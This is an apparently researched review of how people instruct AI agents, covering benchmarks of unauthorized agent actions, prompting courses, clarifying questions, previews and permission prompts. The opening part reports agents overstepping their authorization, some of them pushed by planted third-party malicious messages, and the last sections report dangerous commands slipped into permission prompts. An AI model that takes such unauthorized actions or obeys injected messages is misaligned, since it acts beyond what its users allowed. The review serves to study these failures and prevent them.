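Zhang and colleagues built every task around a known way of overstepping and added some pressure to do it. In 118 of the tasks, the pressure was a malicious message planted by a third party. The tasks therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. Ordinary requests probably lead to fewer unauthorized actions. However, the researchers counted only the actions on their lists, so they would have missed any other kind.

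In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the type of pressure, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5% of runs) than when a malicious message was present (17.6%). The everyday pressures included vague instructions, but many were unrelated to the user's wording. One was a collection of material so large that the agent lost track of an early detail about its limits, much as Yue's agent apparently did.

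The harness mattered for some models. With the same instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third. Part of what looks like a model's failure may therefore come from the software around it.

Throughout each run, the agent could consult a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed. A careful human who asked this user before each doubtful step would have stayed within bounds, so by the reader test, most of the failures would be at least partly the model's fault. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. These figures don't prove that asking helped, because agents may ask more on tasks where the limits are easier to see. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked a question, the first question came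 after the first unauthorized action.

Counting unauthorized actions can also make an agent look better than it is. *DelegationBench* (2026) points out that this test measures only overreach, and only when agents act. An agent that asked permission for everything would get a perfect score even though it would be nearly useless.

Careful readers can also disagree about what a user has authorized, so one reader's judgment may not settle the question. In one task, the user told the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The person checking the results thought this went beyond the instruction, while the language model used to judge the runs treated the additions as harmless context. They disagreed on only three of the 100 runs they both judged, including this one.

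## Teaching people to give fuller instructions

After an agent failed, the experienced users in Mittal and colleagues' study most often changed how they wrote their instructions. A course could teach people to do this before anything goes wrong, but different people may need different lessons. An office manager who types "clear out the old client files" may have to learn that the agent has no information about how long the firm keeps its records. A manager who already understands this may still need practice in noticing which facts they have left out of a request. Any manager would do well to read the list of files before the agent deletes them.

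*Advancing AI Literacy in the US Workplace*, from the think tank AEI, describes a voluntary US framework that treats how AI works, effective prompting, and evaluating AI output as separate subjects. Success can mean that people write fuller instructions, get better results, or keep doing either months later, and few studies have measured more than one of these.

### How the machine works

Teachers usually correct a beginner's idea of the computer by teaching a notional machine, a simplified account of how the computer carries out a program. Benedict du Boulay, who introduced the concept, described it as "the general properties of the machine that one is learning to control", according to *Separating Algorithmic Thinking and Programming*. The account leaves out circuits and keeps what a programmer needs to predict a result, such as the fact that the computer runs one line at a time and that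 a new value in a variable replaces the old one.

Beginners can't see this in the code, so they need to learn it separately. *Notional Machines in Computing Education* describes such facts as things a programmer "just has to 'know'", and treats notional machines as a way to draw novices' attention to them.

Suppose a student wants to swap two numbers and writes this:

```
A = 5
B = 8
A = B
B = A
```

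To *trace* the program by hand, the student writes down what each variable holds after every line.

| After the line | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A = 5 | 5 | nothing yet |
| B = 8 | 5 | 8 |
| A = B | 8 | 8 |
| B = A | 8 | 8 |

The student expected 8 and 5, but the third line erased the 5, so the last line had nothing to swap. The table has a column for each variable but none for the student's intention, which makes tracing a direct remedy for Pea's superbug. Tracing also gives practice in following a whole program, which Kurland and colleagues' students couldn't do even when they understood single lines.

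In a summary for teachers, the Raspberry Pi Foundation (2023) puts tracing at the most basic level of learning to program, before explaining and writing code. It describes a method by Hertz and Jump in which classes start with 20 to 30 minutes of tracing.

Students can also act out what the computer does. One holds a card for A, another holds a card for B, and a third reads out the lines. When the reader gets to "A = B", the student holding A must cross out the 5 and write 8, even if everyone can see that the 5 will be needed. Teachers call lessons without a computer "unplugged". In *Programming Unplugged*, Munasinghe (2023) developed activities of this kind that model basic programming concepts, and studied how teachers could alternate them with ordinary programming lessons.

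Richard Mayer reviewed the classic evidence that a notional machine helps in *The Psychology of How Novices Learn Computer Programming* (1981). In the experiments, people who had never programmed read a short manual for a simple language similar to BASIC. Before reading it, some studied a model of the computer made of familiar objects. Data arrived at a ticket window, memory was a scoreboard that the computer could erase and rewrite, the program was a shopping list with an arrow pointing to the current line, and results went onto a notepad.

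People who hadn't seen the model did as well as those who had, or better, on problems much like those in the manual, such as writing a single statement. The model helped with problems the manual had not prepared people for. Those who had studied the model were about twice as likely to work out what a short program without a loop would do, and were also better at writing programs with loops. Hardly anyone in either group could explain a program with a loop.

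In another experiment, Mayer showed everyone the model, half before they read the manual and half afterwards. Those who saw it first did better on most of the unfamiliar problems, so the benefit didn't come only from having more information. The model probably helped them make sense of each new statement as they read about it.

Mayer tested people on new problems soon after they had read the manual, so the experiments don't show how long the gains lasted. They also don't show that the model changed anyone's belief about what computers understand, since people might have become better at predicting what programs would do because they now had a method.

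A notional machine for AI would have to be different, because nobody can work out a language model's answer line by line. A user can still trace where the agent would get its information. The office manager, for example, could list the facts that the right result depends on and ask where the agent would find each one.

| Fact | Where the agent could find it |
|---|---|
| Which drive is nearly full | On the drives |
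| How long the firm keeps records | In the firm's policy, if the agent can open it |
| Whether a client who left in the spring counts as old | Nowhere, until the manager decides |

No experiment appears to have tested an exercise like this. It has an advantage over simply warning people that AI doesn't understand them, because that warning is out of date and could lead users to hunt for keywords, as the students who wrote for "Charlie" did.

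### Practice in saying what is needed

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024), Ma, Shen and colleagues tested a course that had people practice stating *requirements*, the conditions a result has to meet. The course taught almost nothing about how language models work.

The researchers recruited 32 people with little or no background in language technology and randomly assigned them to requirement training or an ordinary introduction to prompting. They excluded two who lost interest during the session, so the results cover 15 people in each group. The session took an hour and a half, including 20 minutes for a first test, 40 for training and 20 for a second test.

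In each test, participants saw two existing programs and wrote prompts to make a language model reproduce them. One was a game they could play, either tic-tac-toe or Connect Four. The other was a chatbot, shown in a few sample conversations, that either planned trips or outlined texts. The researchers had changed the programs so that a model wouldn't get them right by default. The tic-tac-toe game, for instance, crossed out the winning squares. Nobody got the same program in both tests, and the researchers varied the order.

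The comparison group watched a 20-minute video with common advice, such as giving clear instructions, specifying a format and assigning the model a role. Then they practiced freely with ChatGPT on two other programs, a Tetris game and an assistant for correcting emails.

The requirement group worked on the same two programs but never wrote a prompt for them. They described what each program should do to a tutoring chatbot, which compared their description with an expert's list. It responded to gaps and mistakes in three ways:

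- It gave hints. Someone who hadn't mentioned the title might get the question "What's on top of the board?"
- When a participant got a requirement right, it showed the expert's wording.
- For the game, it could build a faulty version from what the participant had written. "Use keys to move pieces" might produce a Tetris game in which the pieces could also move up.

The third response also teaches participants about the machine. Anyone who has played Tetris knows that pieces don't move up, but a participant who left this out saw what could happen when the program relied only on the words. The course therefore combined practice with a small demonstration against the hidden-mind belief, and the trial can't separate their effects.

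Each prompt's score was the average of two measures: the share of the expert's requirements it stated correctly, and the share of the wanted features that appeared when GPT-4o followed it. The researchers later had a newer model, o3-mini, follow the same prompts and recalculated the scores.

| Group | Score before training | Gain with GPT-4o | Gain with o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement training | 21.9% | 19.1 points | 23 points |
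| Video and free practice | 24.8% | 0.7 points | 2 points |

In the trained group, the share of requirements that people stated correctly rose by 25.4 percentage points, while the share of features in the output rose by 12.7. One reason the output improved less is that a model includes some features even when the prompt omits them. GPT-4o's simpler versions of Connect Four, for example, always announced whose turn it was, whether or not the prompt mentioned this.

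Omissions fell from 5.6 per person to 3.2, while wrong or unclear requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. This was probably an improvement overall, because prompts with more omissions tended to produce worse programs, whereas the number of wrong or unclear requirements made almost no difference. A model can often correct a mistake if the surrounding text shows what the user meant, but it has nothing to correct when the user leaves a requirement out.

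People got better at writing prompts by practicing something else, probably because specifying the size of a Tetris board, the keys and the title taught them questions that also apply to Connect Four. The feedback was also easier to learn from. When the tutor asked about the top of the board, the participant knew exactly what was missing. When ChatGPT produced a poor game for someone in the other group, the cause could have been a missing requirement, an unlucky choice of words or chance. Ma and colleagues think beginners need this steadier feedback until their prompts are good enough for them to learn from the model's own output.

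The comparison group's experience suggests that advice alone does little. When the researchers asked about prompting strategies afterwards, seven of its 15 members mentioned "be specific", and one said people should give ChatGPT as much information as they can, yet the group's scores had hardly moved. These people knew the rule but still couldn't see which specifics their own prompts lacked, as one would expect if omissions come from overlooked gaps or a conversational habit rather than a stated belief.

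A popular tool that rewrites prompts automatically didn't make up the difference either. When Ma and colleagues ran everyone's prompts through it, the comparison group's gain rose to 7.3 points, well below the 19.1 that the trained group achieved without it. The tool would add a message for a tied game, which most people want, but it never added an instruction to cross out the winning squares to any of the 51 prompts that lacked one.

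This trial is the best evidence that teaching can produce fuller instructions, but it has important limits. The trained group practiced requirements and also had a tutor that knew the right answers. A fairer comparison would give the other group an equally attentive tutor for ordinary prompting advice. The second test came straight after the training, so the trial didn't measure lasting change. Even the trained participants averaged only 41%, with a best score of 63%.

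For someone instructing an agent, the biggest limit is that participants could see the programs during the test. They had to notice features and put them into words. The office manager has to remember the seven-year rule with no reminder on the screen, and no tutor has a list that includes it. Forgetting a requirement in the trial also had only minor consequences, such as a game without a title. It is still unknown whether the training would help people remember constraints, which agents break most easily when nobody states them.

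### Courses and tips that changed little

The video in that trial resembles much of the prompting advice people get at work. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a longer course of this kind, lasting two hours, with 29 science journalists in Switzerland. The course covered the elements of a prompt, adding examples, asking the model to reason in steps, improving a prompt over several attempts, and the risks of using AI. Before and after the course, each journalist used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn the summary of a medical article into a social media post of up to 280 characters.

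Afterwards, the journalists' average rating of their own skill rose from 3.38 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale. They found ChatGPT slightly less helpful than before (4.76, down from 4.93), though that change could be due to chance. They may have become more realistic. Bashardoust and colleagues mention an earlier study by Theophilou and colleagues, in which training in prompting gave students a better understanding of what language models can't do.

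An expert scored the posts for accuracy without knowing which ones came from before the course, subtracting points for errors and adding points for depth. Scores rose for an article on psychiatric hospitalization and fell for one on gun violence, but neither change was statistically significant. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the value of the training depends on how complex the article is.

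There is a simpler explanation. Half the journalists wrote about hospitalization before the course and gun violence after it, and the other half did the reverse. Arranging the average scores by group shows what happened:

| Group | Hospitalization article | Gun violence article |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalization first | −2.31 (before training) | −1.06 (after) |
| Gun violence first | −1.08 (after) | −0.15 (before) |

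The second group did better on both articles, including the one it wrote about before any training. These scores could occur even if the course had no effect, because the journalists in that group may have been more careful writers to begin with. Averaged over the two articles, accuracy rose by only 0.16 points. The experiment included too few journalists to rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

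The study had no untrained group, because only the order of the articles was random. It also measured the posts, not the prompts, so it can't show whether the journalists' instructions became fuller. The task left little room for fuller instructions anyway, since the summary already contained the facts ChatGPT needed. The results do show that people can finish a course feeling more skilled without producing noticeably more accurate work.

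Advice that appears while people work helps only if they use it, though it might seem more promising than a course. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, 16 people who weren't AI experts tried to complete tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with two AI assistants. One was an ordinary chatbot. The other drew on the software's documentation and responded to each prompt with suggestions for improving it, including a rewritten version the user could send as it was.

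Only 5 of the 16 participants used the suggestions. Seven were confident that they already knew how to write prompts. One participant said that starting with a vague question was easier because they could refine it later. The timing of the advice can't have helped, since it appeared only after the user had pressed "send".

Yet many of these people had trouble with their prompts. Eleven struggled to find the right terms, especially for visual effects in PowerPoint. One tried "flip" and "move" without knowing whether the software used those words. Vocabulary probably matters more here than in the coding prompts that Lucchetti and colleagues studied, because the name of a menu command can determine which instructions the AI gives. Two participants got the answers they wanted by breaking the task into parts and asking about each one, such as how to insert a shape and then how to animate it.

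Nobody finished a task with either assistant. On average, people completed 45% of the PowerPoint work with the assistant that offered suggestions and 35% with the other. In Excel, the figures were 55% and 40%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study couldn't isolate the effect of the suggestions because the assistant that offered them also had the documentation. The study showed more clearly that most people ignored the help, even though using it took only a click or two.

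### Learning to check the result

The same study shows why fuller instructions aren't enough. An expert rated the ordinary chatbot's PowerPoint instructions as 37.5% accurate on average, but half the participants thought its help was accurate. One of them searched PowerPoint for a "zigzag" animation that the chatbot had invented, and wondered why "all the burden" of finding it had fallen on the user. Only three participants recognized that a language model sometimes makes false statements. A better prompt might have made the chatbot less likely to invent a menu option, but the user would still have needed to know what to do when the option wasn't there.

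Checking can also reveal what an instruction lacks. Many of Ma and colleagues' participants never asked for a message announcing a tie because they hadn't tried a game that ended in one. A person who tests only the normal case will see a working program and have no reason to add to the instructions. The office manager could similarly ask the agent what it would do with a few awkward files, such as the records of a client who left six years ago.

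Practice with requirements may make people better at revising prompts, because a list of what the result should contain gives them something to check it against. After the second test, Ma and colleagues showed participants what ChatGPT did with one of their prompts and let them revise it. In the trained group, eight of 15 people changed or added a requirement, five of them with complete success. In the comparison group, only two changed a requirement, while eight altered the wording or grammar and five changed nothing.

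But people who give fuller instructions don't necessarily check the results more carefully. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 and recorded which of 11 helpful habits each user showed. When Claude produced output such as a document or code, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and provide examples (13.4). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1).

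Perhaps people stop asking questions about a polished result because it looks finished. They may also have checked it in ways that wouldn't appear in the conversation, such as running the code. If the first explanation is right, a course that teaches only how to write fuller instructions could leave people with better-looking results that they examine less.

People who use an agent also have to learn when to check its work. They can read a letter after the agent has written it, but the manager has to look at the list of files before the agent deletes them. None of these studies included training in how to tell the two cases apart.

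### What skilled users do

Another way to decide what to teach is to copy the habits of people who already use AI well. Two large analyses from 2026 try to identify those habits, and a third compares experienced users with newer ones.

In their study of ChatGPT conversations, Potts and Sudhof found that skilled users' failures were easier to see and that these users also worked differently. The user refined the work with the model over several turns in 93% of the most fluent conversations, compared with fewer than 1% of the least fluent. Failures were more common among the most fluent users (64% of conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent), but these users also brought harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5.

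Potts and Sudhof found that more fluent users had more success, after allowing for the complexity of the task, the length of the conversation and the subject. They conclude that these users succeed because they push back, ask questions and refine their goals, and that other people can learn to do the same.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A language model rated each user's fluency from the conversation, including its outcome, and language models also judged whether the conversation had failed. A user whose conversation ended well may have been rated more fluent for that reason. Adjusting for length creates another problem, because length is partly a result of failure. Beginners' conversations may be long because the answers kept going wrong, and skilled users' because the work was going well, so comparing conversations of equal length could favor the skilled users.

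A person who knows a subject well can spot a bad answer, explain what is wrong with it and judge the next attempt. That knowledge would lead them both to push back and to succeed. Telling beginners to push back wouldn't give them that knowledge, and a beginner who challenges a correct answer may end up with a worse one.

Anthropic's index has a similar problem. Users who built on earlier answers showed an average of 2.67 other good habits, compared with 1.33 for users who didn't. But the index counted a habit as present if it appeared anywhere in a conversation, so longer conversations gave users more chances to show one. The index also doesn't measure whether the habits led to better results. Anthropic says that its findings are correlational, and that it has yet to find out whether encouraging people to refine their work makes them evaluate it more critically.

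Advice based on this research can also conflict with experimental results. Anthropic recommends staying in the conversation and treating the first answer as a starting point, whereas Laban and colleagues' results support putting every requirement in the first message. Both could be right if it helps users to state the facts they already know in the first message and refine matters of taste as they discover them. A course would have to teach people to tell these two kinds of requirements apart.

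The third analysis comes closest to measuring lasting change. In a report on Claude use in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier group's conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap shrank to about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and was about 4 points when they also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded.

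These users may have learned to give better instructions, but the report acknowledges that early adopters differ from other people, and that those who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. A simple example shows how much people leaving could raise the success rate. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half already write clear instructions and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half succeed 60% of the time on the same tasks, so the average is 70%. Over six months, 10 of the clear writers and 30 of the others give up. The 60 people who remain succeed (40 × 80% + 20 × 60%) / 60 = 73.3% of the time, which is more than 3 points above the original average even though nobody has learned anything.

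Only random assignment can settle whether teaching a habit helps, because it ensures that the people who learn it don't differ systematically from the rest. Larger trials are on the way. *Using Generative AI Well* is a planned trial with about 2,200 students at 74 schools. Half of the schools will get a 90-minute workshop on generative AI before the standard training in applications that every class receives. *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, a laboratory experiment due to end on December 18, 2026, divides students learning about economics into four groups. One has no AI, one has AI alone, one has AI and training in prompting, and one has AI, the training, and incentives to use AI well. Comparing the second and third groups will show what the training adds. The main outcome is how much the students learn, though, so a better result wouldn't necessarily mean that they had written fuller instructions.

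No randomized trial appears to have tested whether teaching people to instruct agents prevents the most serious failures. Researchers could run one by teaching half of a firm's office staff to list the facts and limits that a job depends on, waiting two months, and then asking everyone to have an agent clear out a copy of a shared drive. The staff would know the firm's rule on keeping records, but the task wouldn't mention it. Comparing how many people in each group stated the rule would show whether the trained staff still gave fuller instructions after two months, and comparing how many records were wrongly deleted would show whether the training had prevented errors.

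## Interfaces and agents that draw out what was left unsaid

Even trained users forget to mention things, so some designers have tried to make the system find what is missing. An agent can ask a question, show a plan or preview before it acts, offer a form, or hold an action until the user confirms it. All of these take the user's time, and using them for every small detail would take longer than doing the job by hand.

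### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask a question if the loss it can expect to avoid by knowing the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement that its answer makes possible. In terms of losses, the rule is to ask when:

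*L*(now) − *L*(answer) > *c*

*L*(now) is the expected loss if the agent takes the best action it can without asking. *L*(answer) is the expected loss if it asks first and then takes the best action, averaged over the answers the user might give. *c* is the loss from interrupting the user.

Suppose the office agent has found the right drive and needs to know only how long the firm keeps client records. It assigns a 90% probability to five years and 10% to seven. Answering a question takes the manager two minutes. If the agent deletes too little, the manager spends five minutes on a second request. If it deletes too much, restoring the files from a recoverable bin takes five minutes, but replacing permanently deleted ones takes 600 minutes.

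| What the agent does | Expected cost if the manager can undo the deletion | Expected cost if nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes files over five years old | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 minutes | 0.1 × 600 = 60 minutes |
| Deletes files over seven years old | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 minutes | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 minutes |
| Asks first | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

With a recoverable bin, the best action without asking loses 0.5 minutes. The answer can't save more than that, and asking means a 2-minute interruption, so the agent should go ahead. With permanent deletion, the best action without asking is the seven-year cutoff, which loses 4.5 minutes. The answer would save all 4.5, more than the length of the interruption, so the agent should ask.

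A cautious action can often replace a question. In the second case, an agent that can't ask could still choose the safer option, so it would be wrong to value the question at 60 minutes. If a second request took only one minute, using the seven-year cutoff would take 0.9 minutes on average and would be better than asking.

The user also has to know the answer. If there is only a 40% chance that the manager knows how long the firm keeps records, the question saves 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 minutes on average, which is less than the time it takes. The agent should then use the longer cutoff or look for the firm's policy.

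The rule works only as well as the agent's estimates. An agent that puts the chance of a seven-year retention requirement at one in a thousand will expect a permanent deletion to waste an average of 0.6 minutes and won't ask. An overconfident user makes the same error. An agent that never considers whether the firm has to keep records can't apply the rule.

### How seldom models ask

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted how often people and models tried to make sure they understood each other. They had a language model label each turn in conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Models clarified something in 2% of their turns, and users in 6% of theirs. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as models did. In 45% of turns, the models gave more than the user had asked for.

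Shaikh and colleagues also examined conversations in which a person played the assistant, and those people, like the AI systems, asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. But users corrected a misunderstanding in only 3% of their turns with a human assistant, compared with 18% with an AI system. The researchers say direct comparison is difficult because the tasks differed. Still, the human assistants managed with few questions, so the problem with the models may lie more in when they ask than in how often.

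The researchers then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict from an opening message whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something, and selected messages for which its predictions were confident and correct. Depending on the message, a tested model had to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or simply answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly 23% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Because they nearly always answered, they chose correctly for 96% of the messages that needed no question, but they asked the right kind of question for only about 2% of the others.

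When the researchers used their predictor to decide when a small Llama model should ask a question, the model's score rose to 54%. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a similar predictor had helped choose the messages and decide which replies counted as correct. On ordinary messages, the predictor did only slightly better than chance. RIFTS also doesn't check whether the answer to a question would help, only whether the reply contains the right kind of question.

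The way companies train models may explain why the models seldom ask clarifying questions. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a blog post on recent research, points out that the people who rate responses during training usually see one response at a time. A complete answer looks helpful immediately, but the benefit of a question appears only later in the conversation, which these raters don't see.

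Newer agents ask more questions, but this doesn't always help. In UnderSpecBench, one model asked three times as often in one harness as in another but overstepped just as much in both.

### Questions to simulated users

To measure how much missing information a model can recover by asking questions, researchers need to know exactly what the instruction left out. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn each of 500 detailed reports of real software problems into a vague summary. Six models then tried to fix the problems under three conditions: with the complete report, with the summary alone, and with the summary and a chance to question a simulated user who had the complete report.

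Every model did better when it could ask questions than when it had only the summary. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 3.1 54%. These percentages include problems that the models could have fixed without asking, so asking questions accounts for only part of each figure. The instructions also said that the user was holding back details and required the models to ask about them.

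In a second experiment, the researchers randomly gave each model either a complete report or a summary and let it decide whether to ask questions. They also varied the wording of the instructions. The most neutral version said the model could ask if anything was unclear, while the strongest warned that its success depended on having every detail.

| Model | Asked nothing about a vague summary (neutral → strong wording) | Asked about a complete report (neutral → strong wording) |
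|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% → 94% | 30% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

The stronger wording helped Claude Sonnet 4 ask when it needed to, but it made Llama ask about almost everything and DeepSeek ask less. Qwen never asked. These models are now old, and current ones may respond more sensibly, but anyone who adds "ask me if anything is unclear" to an instruction should check how their model responds to it.

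The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first, then asked roughly four questions per problem, mostly about what the software was doing wrong. Qwen, when forced to ask, asked six and got about as much information, and some of its questions were about details it could have found in the code. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the simulated user didn't know. In the office, an agent should find out for itself which drive is full and save its questions for facts that only the manager knows.

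Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model by simulating how a conversation might continue after each possible reply. A reply scored higher if the simulated conversations that followed it tended to end well, so a question could outscore an immediate answer.

With simulated users, the trained model did 18.5% better on average than the best comparison model. That is a relative improvement from a low base; in mathematics, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The training also made the model ask more needless questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

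Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to ask about details missing from image requests. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of missing details it had recovered.

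When the model could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

The trained models were better at choosing what to ask than at judging when to stop. When they decided for themselves how many questions to ask, they usually asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details than when the number was fixed.

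### Questions to real users

Simulated users are usually more patient and orderly than people. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* reports a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which real users wrote in shorter fragments, changed direction unexpectedly and expressed more emotion than simulated ones. A method that works in simulation may therefore fail with people who are busy or annoyed.

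Wu and colleagues tested their model, CollabLLM, with 201 people recruited online to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model told to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. People also spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the model only told to ask questions.

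One participant complained that the model with the added instruction "asked me the same questions over and over". Training seems to have produced better-timed questions than the instruction did, although someone complained that CollabLLM also asked for information they had already given.

Participants rated their own documents, so the trial doesn't show whether other readers would have preferred them. The researchers also required at least eight turns. Someone who wanted a quick draft might have found the questions more irritating than these participants did.

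In the trial by Pranav M R and colleagues, 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered up to 15 questions, and could stop at any time. Every participant used both the original and the trained model.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
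| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity of the final image to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model's questions produced nearly twice the gain in similarity and took less time, though both gains were small (identical images would have a similarity of 1). People answered fewer questions but wrote and read more, because each exchange was longer. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean the task took less mental effort. A computer calculated the similarity, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a person would have liked the image more.

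Although the participants could look at the photograph throughout and often wrote quite long prompts, with a median of 74 words, they still left out enough for good questions to make a difference. But the photograph also made the questions easy to answer, and a manager who hasn't decided which clients count as old has nothing like it to consult.

People may also react more strongly than simulations suggest when an agent acts without asking. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes an agent that adds study sessions to a user's calendar, sometimes after asking and sometimes without. Language models acting as judges judged the agent fairly leniently when it did too much or too little by itself. In a study with people, one such misjudgment sharply reduced their trust.

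### Showing the plan or the result first

An agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed. In AM-Bench, for example, agents rarely asked questions when a constraint was missing. Showing the user what the agent is about to do doesn't depend on the agent noticing a gap.

Suppose the office agent doesn't account for the firm's record-keeping rules. Before deleting anything, it could still report that it found 412 files, the newest from November 2021. The manager, who forgot the seven-year rule while typing, might remember it on seeing the date. People usually find it easier to recognize a mistake than to list in advance everything that could go wrong.

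An agent's plan can look right and still be wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much people could take part in each stage.

Taking part helped people repair poor plans and correct errors as the agent worked, though in some tasks they made the plan worse. It didn't make them better at judging when to trust the result, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people. Taking part also required more mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions.

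These results suggest that a preview should show something the user can judge. A manager may not know whether "filter by modification date, then remove matches" is a good method, but can recognize the name of a client who left last year. A plan that lists only the steps will mainly help users catch mistakes in method.

Previews may also lose their effect over time. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, people came to trust the system's help with editing plans as they used it, but checked its work less carefully later in the session. Checking less might be sensible if the help was reliable, or they might have been tired.

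Showing users a rough draft can also help them discover what they want, as Kim and colleagues' trained model did for people with writing tasks. But an agent that drafts by editing the only copy of a file can do lasting damage, so a trial run on a copy is safer.

### Comments, forms and limits

Users who have seen a result still have to explain what is wrong with it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about how they do this with chatbots. Many repeated their request, started again or did the job themselves. The inexperienced users often gave up, and one said of giving feedback, "I didn't know it was possible."

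The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, which kept the same underlying model but added several aids to the chatbot interface. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two answers side by side, or undo a change. They could also get advice on a message before sending it, or open a panel with questions from the model about what they meant.

Twenty people used both FeedbackGPT and ordinary ChatGPT to write short proposals about their own ideas and experiences.

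| Feedback from participants | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Was clearly worded | 78% | 85% (not a significant change) |
| Average length | 242 characters | 585 characters |

The aids got people to say more, including more of what mattered. However, participants rated the quality of the writing almost the same with FeedbackGPT (3.91 out of 5) as with ChatGPT (3.87), and their own productivity was also rated almost the same (3.65 and 3.63). Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

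The improvement in specific feedback comes partly from the design itself, since a comment attached to a sentence already identifies what to change. The comparison also concerns feedback on an answer, not the original instruction. Sharma and colleagues relied on participants' own ratings, so independent readers might still have seen an improvement in the writing.

A more structured aid can help users set constraints. Clicking "Always Allow" ordinarily gives an agent unlimited use of a tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which instead offers permission within a boundary and lets users write their own limits, such as never opening files outside a particular folder or sending email only to addresses at one company.

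In a study with 16 people and nine tasks, participants granted limited permissions about 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as without it. The form reminded them that they could set a limit and made one easy to choose. It would help the office manager keep the agent off the working drive, but it might not protect six-year-old records on the archive drive, because the manager would still have to think of a limit based on age.

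### Whether people read what they approve

A confirmation prompt is supposed to be the last protection against a bad instruction or a misinterpreted one. It works only if the person reads it and understands what will happen. Before the study in *Options, Not Clicks* began, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

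*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

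The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences than real users would. But most missed the danger even early in a session, so showing fewer prompts probably won't be enough.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison doesn't measure how often the check would also have blocked harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because people can leave the agent running longer without prompts.

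An automated check is well suited to catching a command that erases an entire drive, which is dangerous whoever gives it. It is less suited to catching the deletion of six-year-old records, which looks like ordinary tidying unless the check has access to the firm's policy. The check could still stop every permanent deletion and ask the manager, but then the manager would have to notice the problem.

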